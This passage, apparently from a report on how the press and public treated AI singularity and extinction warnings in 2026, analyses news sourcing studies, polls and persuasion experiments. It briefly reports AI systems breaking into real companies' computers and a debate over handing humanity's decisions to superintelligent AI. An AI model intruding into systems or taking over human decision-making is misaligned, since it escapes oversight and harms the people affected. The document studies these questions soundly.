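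Two episodes aren't enough to show which explanation is right. They differ in the speaker, the message, the medium and the month, and any of these differences, or others nobody has proposed, could explain the outcome equally well. The contrast was also less sharp at the time than it looks in hindsight, since Romano thought Altman might be right, while Trump and Huang rejected the fears Coxon had raised. Views don't measure belief either, because people also look at things they think are ridiculous. Coxon's first post had 169 million views and 790,000 likes, fewer than one like for every 200 views. To separate the explanations, somebody would have to show similar readers the same warning and change one feature at a time, as Hovland and Weiss did with the names under their articles.

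### Handing over the decisions

In November the argument shifted from whether AI might take power to whether people should give it power. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Altman had sounded delighted by the singularity in July, but nothing he said then required people to give up control.

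Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. Both sides could be telling the truth, because employees can hold views that their chief executive rejects.

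Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but less clear when machines also run the power grid, diagnose patients and write most of the code, though each of these is also a task. In the Kaczynski passage that disturbed Joy, people come to depend on machines in a similar way, without ever voting to be governed by them.

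## How news coverage decides who is heard

In November, the opinions of some Anthropic employees started an argument over who should make humanity's decisions, and leaders at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic continued it. Almost anyone could have a view on that question, but reporters mostly cover the views of people in senior positions. This explains much about which singularity forecasts reach the public, and in what form.

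### "CEO said a thing"

When Altman said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived, reporters could confirm within minutes that he had said it. To check whether he was right, they would have had to choose a definition, find people who study the subject, and perhaps end up without a clear answer. A headline like ABC7 News's, that Altman "claims AI singularity has arrived", doesn't require that check because it is true even if Altman is wrong. The story then opens with his claim and leaves any doubts for later paragraphs.

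In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, the technology journalist Karl Bode describes an extreme version of this, in which reporters repeat an executive's claims with "absolutely no context, correction, or challenge whatsoever". His four mock rules forbid reporters to challenge the claim, mention the executive's past failures, quote an independent expert, or check later whether the claim came true. One of his examples is a *Fortune* headline announcing four "bold predictions" from Musk, including robot surgeons in three years and immortality.

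The fourth rule matters most for forecasts with a date. If nobody checks them later, forecasters face no consequences for missing the date, and their next prediction gets the same kind of headline.

In *CEO said a thing!*, Marcus recommended Bode's essay as a "blistering guide" to lazy journalism. He later used the title phrase to criticize reports of the singularity remarks. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody else had bothered to ask the executives what they meant, although Hassabis had told at least one reporter.

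Some of the coverage broke Bode's rules too. Electrek compared Musk's posts with his record, The Jerusalem Post consulted a professor, and The Week quoted critics after the executives. These stories suggest a milder pattern than Bode's, in which the leader comes first but the sceptic still gets a few paragraphs lower down. It is hard to know which pattern is more common, because Bode picked headlines that made his point and did not count how many stories quote a sceptic or where in the story the quote appears.

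Bode thinks American journalism works this way because it exists to serve the wealthy. A commenter on Marcus's post offered the simpler explanation that "CEO says a cool thing!" gets more clicks than the same headline with a doubt attached, and takes less time to write. The commenter's explanation fits the events of 2026 better. A press that existed only to protect investors would have had good reason to ignore Coxon's warning, but news outlets spread it too, and it helped prompt calls for a ban on what the leading AI companies are trying to build.

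### Whom journalists call

Two studies from Oxford's Reuters Institute, both predating ChatGPT, measured the industry's share of AI coverage. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry accounted for 33 percent of the individual sources and universities for 17 percent.

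Many of the academics in the news also had company ties, which can make their views less independent. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) identified the 150 most-cited AI scholars at British universities and the 150 most-cited at American ones, then counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned each scholar in connection with AI between 1980 and September 2019.

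| | Scholars with industry ties | Scholars without |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scholars | 49 | 251 |
| Share of academic citations | 18.3% | 81.7% |
| Share of news mentions | 64.8% | 35.2% |

The scholars with industry ties received about nine times as many mentions per person as the others, although researchers cited their work only slightly more often. The study's statistical model gives larger ratios, about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, but these estimates are very uncertain. Ten people in each country received at least 70 percent of the mentions, and more than half of the scholars received none. The model showed no relation between a scholar's academic citations and press mentions.

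Interviews with British technology journalists help explain why a few names dominate. Finding a new source takes time and may not produce a usable quotation, so reporters on deadline return to people who have been quick and interesting before. One journalist admitted that once you find a person who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Some reporters also reuse quotations from press releases or other outlets, which a tabloid reporter called "basically bridging the line with stealing". As a result, people who have appeared in the news once tend to appear again.

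Scholars with industry ties may get so much news coverage because companies have large press offices. But the companies were also hiring prominent academics, so scholars may have got industry jobs because they were already well known. Brennen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The study shows that being respected by other researchers, as measured by citations, did little to get a scholar into the news. It doesn't show that reporters were consulting bad forecasters, because citations are a poor measure of whether someone can predict the future of AI.

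### Do the people building AI know best?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", according to a Prospect article on the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. The magazine says that people in the industry are believed uncritically whether they promise wonders or predict doom, while journalists ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Quoting more sceptics would not resolve Bender's objection. A story that ends with two paragraphs from a critic would break Bode's third mock rule, but by then readers would already have learned whom to treat as the expert and whom to treat as merely objecting.

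Prospect expresses dismay that so few journalists examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. It says journalists assumed that the people making the technology "know best".

A good reply to this is that builders know things that outsiders don't. They have used unreleased models, read the results of internal tests, and know whether their company has a serious plan for safety. When Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, his job made him a far better source than a professor would have been.

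Insiders are also better placed to say what the companies are trying to do. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told Congress that people in public and policy debates often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". Anyone who dismissed talk of AGI as marketing would have badly misjudged how the companies would spend their money.

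Fisher and Severini add that governments can't regulate AI effectively without the companies' cooperation, and that most people understand the technology too poorly to judge it without help. But they point out that even people who understand today's systems in detail can know little for certain about a machine that does not exist yet. Hinton has similarly put the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI down to temperament, and explained his own worry by saying that he was "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini conclude that debates about AI's future need a broader idea of expertise.

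People who work on AI do not all agree with Coxon and Hubinger either. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that most do not share the worry. The survey predates the advances of 2026, and many AI researchers have never worked on the largest models. But it shows that "the experts" can mean very different groups of people. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy is also unlikely to join a company trying to build it, so agreement inside such a company is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random.

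Outsiders also make mistakes. Prospect says that the real successes of AI in recent years have come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But by the time Coxon resigned, GPT-5.5 Pro, a general-purpose OpenAI model, had solved the problem Erdős posed in 1946. A reader who trusted only the critics would have had a worse idea of what AI could do than one who listened to the laboratories.

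It seems reasonable to defer to builders about what their systems can do now and what precautions they have taken, as long as outsiders can check some of it. A forecast of what will happen to humanity over ten years depends on much more, including how governments and competitors behave. Builders have no special authority on how much power their companies should have. Bender's demand for "many different kinds of expertise" is strongest on this question, because she wants that expertise as a counterweight to the technology companies.

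Critics sometimes get the headline. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, a Seattle television station made Bender the subject of its report. KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) quotes her asking regulators to attend to "the real harms", including damage to the environment, labour, education and health care. Bender works in Seattle, so a local station had an obvious reason to call her. Even here, the company's share listing prompted the story.

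### Does coverage swing between ridicule and alarm?

The longest study of AI coverage, Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gives little support to the idea that the press laughs at the singularity one year and panics about it the next. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its outlook on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and fears it contained from a list that included both a good and a bad singularity.

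Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds rose steeply in number after 2009. The share of AI articles mentioning the fear that people would lose control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level.

The last result is based on only 231 mentions of losing control, which the workers found across thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Such errors would make the trend less clear, but they would create a false rise only if they became more common over time.

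Fast and Horvitz had no category for ridicule. The closest was the complaint that AI was making too little progress, which peaked in 1988, at the start of an "AI winter", a period when interest in the field collapsed. It then declined, apart from a recent uptick, while the fear of losing control became more common. This looks more like a slow change from disappointment to worry than a repeated swing. But Fast and Horvitz used yearly totals, so they could not have detected a quick change like the one between July and September 2026.

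*The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) examined Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, an association that became popular after the last quarter of 2014. Neri and Cozman attribute this to public statements by experts rather than to any actual disaster. The timing fits Musk's remark about the demon in October 2014 and Hawking's comments to the BBC that December. It also fits Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out a few months before Musk's remark.

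Some of these speakers were hardly experts on AI. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, writes that Hawking and Musk popularized doomsday scenarios despite having little or no knowledge of AI programming, and that they influenced the policy debate between 2014 and 2018. In his account, much of the influence that Neri and Cozman credit to expertise came from fame. Neri and Cozman's finding is also out of date in one respect, because they wrote before AI models had broken into real companies' computers. By September 2026, the public was able to react to incidents as well as to speakers.

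The subject seems to have become common in newspapers somewhat later than on Twitter. A University of Nottingham blog post reported more than 2,000 English-language news items on AI and existential risk since 2005, with the number rising markedly from around 2017.

More recent research suggests that different news outlets focus on different concerns at the same time. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a sample of 300 harms that people had also sorted.

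When covering the safety and failures of AI systems, American outlets that a media-rating site classed as left-biased wrote about weak safeguards, such as "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-biased outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities and the possible end of humanity. The evidence for this contrast is thin. Allaham and colleagues illustrate it with quotations but do not count how often each theme appeared, and the right-biased group contained only about 460 articles. If a fifth of them discussed AI safety, as in the American sample overall, the description of right-biased coverage depends on roughly 90 articles.

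The study has firmer evidence that, at least until late 2024, present harms got more coverage than runaway machines. In its six countries, between 25 and 45 percent of the articles covered social, economic and environmental harms, and between 31 and 39 percent covered deliberate misuse. Safety and system failures, the category that includes extinction, reached 21.4 percent at most. By contrast, Prospect writes that the existential-risk story "so excites the media" and that many critics regard it as a distraction from present harms.

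Much of the coverage of misuse expressed a fear of the people controlling AI, which doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent. Right-biased outlets warned that the government might use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-biased outlets feared that it would help far-right conspiracy theorists.

These patterns can change quickly. In the years that Allaham and colleagues studied, right-biased outlets were the ones writing about extinction. In September 2026, a Republican president called such fears a hoax. That same month, two days after Derbyshire's shocked reaction on Newsnight, the conservative site PJ Media published *The Birth of a Panic* (2026), which mocked Coxon for having "flounced from his job". PJ Media was itself alarmed by what it took to be an orchestrated campaign against technology.

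Most writing about AI is neither mocking nor alarmed. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, reviewed the research in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). Many computer scientists had complained privately of relentlessly negative stories about "killer robots", but a review of 30 published studies found that the coverage was largely positive and treated AI mainly as an economic matter. Early research described British headlines about ChatGPT and similar systems as "oscillating" between promise and danger while "simultaneously" warning of disaster.

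In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models and health from December 2022 to December 2024. They found a similar lack of alternation, with a generally positive tone that became more positive over time. Health is a hopeful subject, though, so this finding may not generalize to how the same outlets cover extinction.

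The most ambitious recent study asks why people fall back on familiar ways of talking about AI at all. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. They also interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. From this material they identified three continuing debates:

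- whether developers build AI by writing down rules or by letting abilities emerge from large-scale training;
- whether an AI system is a passive tool or something more like a mind;
- how people should use AI, and above all whether to slow its development or speed it up.

Even these professionals struggled to keep up with the news, discuss AI with people outside their group, decide who was responsible for its effects, and weigh competing goals. Anthis and colleagues argue that the professionals used frames to cope, and that people's habit of defaulting to particular frames makes nuanced positions hard to promote. A reporter with an hour to write about Altman's podcast presumably tends to do the same. But the study was designed to build a theory, not test one, so it describes which frames compete without showing that ridicule and alarm alternate.

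The evidence suggests that hopeful, worried and dismissive coverage coexisted rather than alternated. Different outlets took these positions in the same years, and sometimes in the same week. These studies can't rule out shorter swings between them, because none tracked ridicule as a separate category. To find such swings, researchers would have to code the same outlets month by month and distinguish articles that report a fear from those that mock it.

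### Why a quotation is not a vote

This last distinction also limits what counting names can show. A story that mocks Altman adds one mention to his total, just as an admiring story does. The count measures standing, meaning whose views journalists thought they had to report. It does not show whether those views persuaded readers, or even the reporter. Similarly, Hovland and Weiss's students learned facts from sources they distrusted, but few were persuaded.

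Coverage can still have an effect without persuading anyone. Zhou and colleagues quote a classic remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Frequent stories about extinction might make voters and politicians feel obliged to discuss it, even if most of them consider it unlikely.

Fast and Horvitz's study has "public perception" in its title, but its main evidence is what *New York Times* journalists wrote. They admit that it is difficult to say whether their results apply to the public. To find out, they trained a program on their *Times* data to recognize the fear of losing control, then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The fear became more common there too. This is useful evidence that the trend was not confined to journalists, but the posts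 came from people who had chosen to write about AI, and some of them may have mentioned the fear only to laugh at it.

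## What the public does with warnings from people it distrusts

Unlike studies of Reddit posts, polls also reach people who would never bring up AI. Several American pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The combination is odd because some of those leaders had spent the month warning about much the same threat.

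### Fear and distrust in the same person

Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* reports a sample of 1,202 people. The two shares add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent of respondents must have given both answers. Respondents therefore don't divide simply into people who believe the companies and are frightened and people who don't and are calm.

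The answers are consistent because "trust" covers several judgments. A respondent can think that Altman knows the subject and is honestly worried, and still expect him to put OpenAI first. In a poll for the news site Politico that asked only about honesty, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). If Politico's respondents distrusted the leaders as much as Quinnipiac's did, then at least about a quarter of Americans consider them sincere without trusting them.

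Distrust also weakens a warning less than it weakens a reassurance. A promise that AI is safe plainly serves the executives' interests, while a claim that it might kill everyone doesn't, unless it is meant as advertising. Distrust can add to the fear, because someone who thinks the people building a dangerous machine are careless or greedy should expect a worse outcome than someone who admires them.

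Many people may not have got the idea from executives. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, against 33 percent who chose AI agents acting on their own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most people worried that AI would harm people on its own, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. This fear of misuse overlaps with fear of AI's makers but is broader, since those misusing it could be criminals, foreign armies or the government as easily as chief executives.

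The 73 percent figure is a loose measure of alarm. It combines people who were very concerned (38 percent) and somewhat concerned (35 percent) about something that "could potentially" happen, so it can include people who think extinction very unlikely.

### What Politico's 63 percent means

Politico's poll came closer to asking how likely people think a catastrophe is, because it had respondents rate the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Polling began the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and Trump called the danger a hoax on the second day of polling. The Express Tribune gives the shares for the three highest ratings, and Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* adds the two lowest.

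| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% |
| Very small | 15% | 78% |
| None | 7% | 85% |

The other 15 percent presumably did not know.

The 63 percent in the headlines is the sum of the first three rows. Politico's summary, quoted by Common Dreams, was that 63 percent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, "could" also covers people who see a very small risk, which would raise the figure to 78 percent. Interia reported that 63 percent see a serious threat, but 26 of those points come from people who called the risk moderate. Without them the figure is 37 percent. Landymore (2026) made the strongest claim, in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People who chose "moderate" might be terrified, but their answer is not evidence of it.

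Landymore also wrote that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", because only 26 percent called the warnings marketing. But respondents who think Amodei means what he says may still think he is wrong.

The 63 percent is ten points higher than the 53 percent YouGov reported eleven months earlier, in October 2025, but this doesn't establish that fear rose, because the two firms did not use the same question and answer options. Politico's data alone can give figures from 17 to 78 percent, depending on where the writer cuts the scale, so the difference in wording could account for the whole gap. The labels are also vague, since one respondent might use "moderate" to mean 5 percent and another might use it to mean 40.

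Older figures have the same problem, but they show that the fear is not new. The American magazine Reason reported that 61 percent of 4,415 adults in a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could threaten the future of civilization.

Two pollsters repeated their questions, so their results can be compared over time. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after the break-ins and Coxon's resignation, the figure was 53 percent. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 39 percent said that AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36 percent in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March, but the margin of error was 3 points, so the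 rise could easily be chance.

So the events of that summer barely show up in the two series that could have recorded them. But both questions are about AI's effects on ordinary life and society, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about whether AI is useful at work.

### How much slower?

Most Americans in these polls wanted AI development to slow down. How many wanted to stop it depended on the choices they had. (The last row is from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, which the Los Angeles Times published on 8 October.)

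| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pause development, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | Which of four options should American companies follow? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | Is development too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

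Politico's poll let people choose a pause, carrying on, or "don't know", which 22 percent chose. It had no answer for those who wanted companies to slow down without stopping. When Quinnipiac included a middle option, it was the most popular answer. CBS News also reports that very few people want AI stopped completely. Politicians who cite the 48 percent as support for a moratorium are probably counting many people who would settle for less.

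Respondents also wanted both speed and safety, which may conflict. In the CBS News survey, most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people which was more important, 73 percent chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Choosing safety in a survey is easy, and nobody knows how many people would still choose it if China took the lead.

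Trump had not persuaded most of his own voters that the danger was a hoax. The Express Tribune reports that 60 percent of them saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 percent of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. According to the breakdown in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent of each group thought destruction almost certain. The clearest difference was in the "significant" answer, which 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters chose. Trump voters were split, with 44 percent for a pause and 40 percent for continuing, while Harris voters favoured a pause by 58 to 28.

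AP-NORC found that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The Democrats had not gained much from this, since few adults thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

### Does distrust make people want regulation?

Distrust of AI companies can't be the only reason people want the government to control them. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans would require the companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Only 74 percent distrusted the companies' leaders, while 24 percent trusted them and 2 percent gave no opinion, so at least 10 percent of Americans trusted the leaders and still wanted the standards.

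Two academic studies disagree about how trust relates to support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government were more inclined to support them. This makes sense, because someone who trusts an industry sees less need to regulate it, and someone who distrusts the government sees less use in giving it new powers.

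Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no significant link between support for regulating AI and trust in technology firms or in government. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Support was higher among people who considered AI risky and people who said they knew more about it, and it rose with age, education and income.

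Differences in the questions probably explain part of the disagreement. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how much people agreed that "AI requires regulation", which even an admirer of OpenAI can support. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI development and banning some systems, which would cost the companies a great deal. Trust in the companies may have little effect on whether people want rules and much more on how strict they want them to be. But the surveys also differ in country and year, so testing this would require a single survey that asks the same people both kinds of question.

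Neither study shows the direction of causation. People might distrust AI companies because they already believe that AI is dangerous and that the companies are building it anyway.

### Does hearing a warning change anyone's mind?

Polls taken after a warning can't isolate its effect, because respondents also saw the news, talked to friends and perhaps used the products. In two studies, researchers asked people about the risk shortly before and after they heard the case for it.

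The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants more public awareness of existential risks, recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through the survey-recruitment website Prolific. It divided them into ten groups of 50, and each group read one news article or watched one video about AI and human extinction. Afterwards, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 percent to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

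The Observatory also asked people to list and rank events that might cause human extinction. Between 26 and 64 percent of each group ranked AI higher afterwards or named it for the first time. This second measure is weak because someone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will naturally think of AI when asked about extinction, whether or not the video convinced them.

Neither measure had a control group. The researchers could have shown another 50 people a video about volcanoes and asked them the same questions, to see how much answers shift just because people answer twice. The study also did not check how long the change lasted. One reader of its published summary warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated.

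Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event, and their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

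The answer format makes this change look larger than it was. Respondents chose one of seven bands, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its band. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, and a few people crossing the line at 60 percent can move a median by those 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 went up and 6 went down.

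Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. The talk may persuade people until they learn the counterarguments, or the experts may have already taken its arguments into account, but ten people are too few to tell.

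The audience was also not typical. Before anyone had spoken, it put the risk at 50 percent, compared with a median of 5 percent among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, although that survey did not tell people to assume that companies would go unimpeded. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be open to its argument. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors, and some listeners may have given the answer they thought was expected, even anonymously.

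The average rise was between 6 and 7 points in both studies. The similarity may be a coincidence, but one article, video or talk could plausibly shift an opinion by that much within the hour. A shift of that size is too small to turn a confident sceptic into a believer.

### Extinction against jobs and children

A warning that raises someone's estimate of the risk might still not lead them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which hopes to mobilize the public on AI.

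A study on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This method forces people to choose, whereas in an ordinary survey they can call everything very important.

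Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last. They were the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the results are less uniform than the abstract's claim that they did worst "across all demographics".

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the result: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The experiment tested none of them. The weapons of mass destruction theme did better than extinction, even though it also reminds people of death.

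The test is also limited because it only ranks messages against one another, so the theme in last place could still be persuasive. Nobody had to sign or send anything. Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could change its ranking. One mental health message, about an AI therapist who "made me doubt what's even real anymore", was so unpopular that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Three different messages about extinction might have put that theme fourth or fifth.

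The ranking is consistent with the polls, because a parent can worry about human survival and still find a message about children more compelling. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Theusch worried about both but put his job first.

Trippenbach and colleagues also address an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that roused the public about a danger that could end civilization. They argue that the danger did not feel abstract because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages might do better now than they did in October 2025, because AI systems have since broken into real companies' computers. But nobody seems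 to have been hurt in those incidents, so they are a much weaker reference point than Hiroshima.

### Changing the messenger

None of the studies so far shows how much the speaker matters, because the speakers also said different things. The Existential Risk Observatory's videos are an example. A reader of the summary noticed that a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking seemed especially effective and suggested that this was because of Hawking's reputation as an uncontroversial genius. Another reader doubted this and credited the smooth delivery of the writer James Barrat, who appears in the same clip. Each group had only 50 people and saw a different text or video, so the data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

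To isolate the speaker's effect, researchers have to change only the named source, as Hovland and Weiss did. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 2,142 Americans, though it concerned AI's effect on the environment, not extinction. Some participants read that AI saves energy, and others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries. Half of each group got the message from a scientist and half from a journalist. A control group read nothing.

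Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each message moved people from that average.

| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message made a difference of about 50 points, compared with at most 2 points for changing the messenger. The messenger mattered for only one of the many outcomes, a preference for refrigerators with AI, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be chance. The negative message also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general.

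This is good evidence that content can matter more than the source, but it was a fairly weak test of the source's influence because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on the authority of science. Hovland and Weiss ran a much stronger test by pairing Oppenheimer with *Pravda*. An AI executive, whose profession 74 percent of Americans distrust, would contrast more sharply with a scientist than a journalist does.

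No experiment described here gives two groups the same warning about AI and attributes it to an executive for one group and a scientist for the other. The closest evidence is a set of poll questions. In 2023 YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some AI development, and 69 percent supported the pause. It then tested three versions of the question, only one of which mentioned the leaders, and support ranged from 58 to 61 percent. Mentioning the leaders therefore seems to have made little difference, but the questions may have differed in other ways, and the public has since learned a lot about those leaders.

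A better experiment would need at least four groups, so that an executive and a scientist could each give both a warning and a reassurance. The executive should lose more credibility when reassuring than when warning if people judge executives by their interests, but the same amount in both cases if people simply dislike executives. The researchers should ask separately whether the speaker is sincere and whether the speaker is right, since many people in the 2026 polls seem to have answered those questions differently.

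Even that experiment would leave out friends and relatives, who may matter most. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s which found that voters were swayed mainly by people they knew personally, and quote Aaronson's remark that many people "believe what their friends believe". A warning from an executive may reach most of the public only after a friend or relative has repeated it, approvingly or as a joke.

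### Richer and better-educated respondents want less caution

The executives who give these warnings are rich and highly educated, and Lundgren and Tallberg's survey provides some evidence on how such people differ from everyone else. In the survey's experiment, respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

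People chose a proposal that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than one that aimed at innovation, roughly four times the gap for either of the other features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so "safety" did not mean preventing extinction.

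Lundgren and Tallberg then compared "elite" respondents with other respondents. They defined elites as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, a group that includes hardly any founders of technology companies. Elite respondents also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than the rest.

Well-off people also have concerns about AI. In the same survey, support for regulating AI rose with education and income. Reason reports that 42 percent of 119 people at a Yale meeting of chief executives in June 2023 believed AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years.

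One possible reason for the gap is that richer people expect to gain more from innovation. The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries is consistent with this. It found that optimism about AI was concentrated among men and the better-off, while women and people on lower incomes worried more. But Lundgren and Tallberg describe their comparison as exploratory, and it does not test any explanation. It also found that elite respondents, although they wanted somewhat less caution, were keener than others to put the government in charge instead of technology firms.

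## What studies of the tech elite find

The founders and investors who make headlines with singularity forecasts seldom answer questionnaires, unlike the managers and professionals in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. Brockmann and colleagues approached each of the hundred richest people in technology and got one face-to-face interview. Researchers therefore mostly study what the tech elite publish, and they have to judge how much a tweet or an essay reveals about the person whose name is on it.

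### Tweets from thirty billionaires

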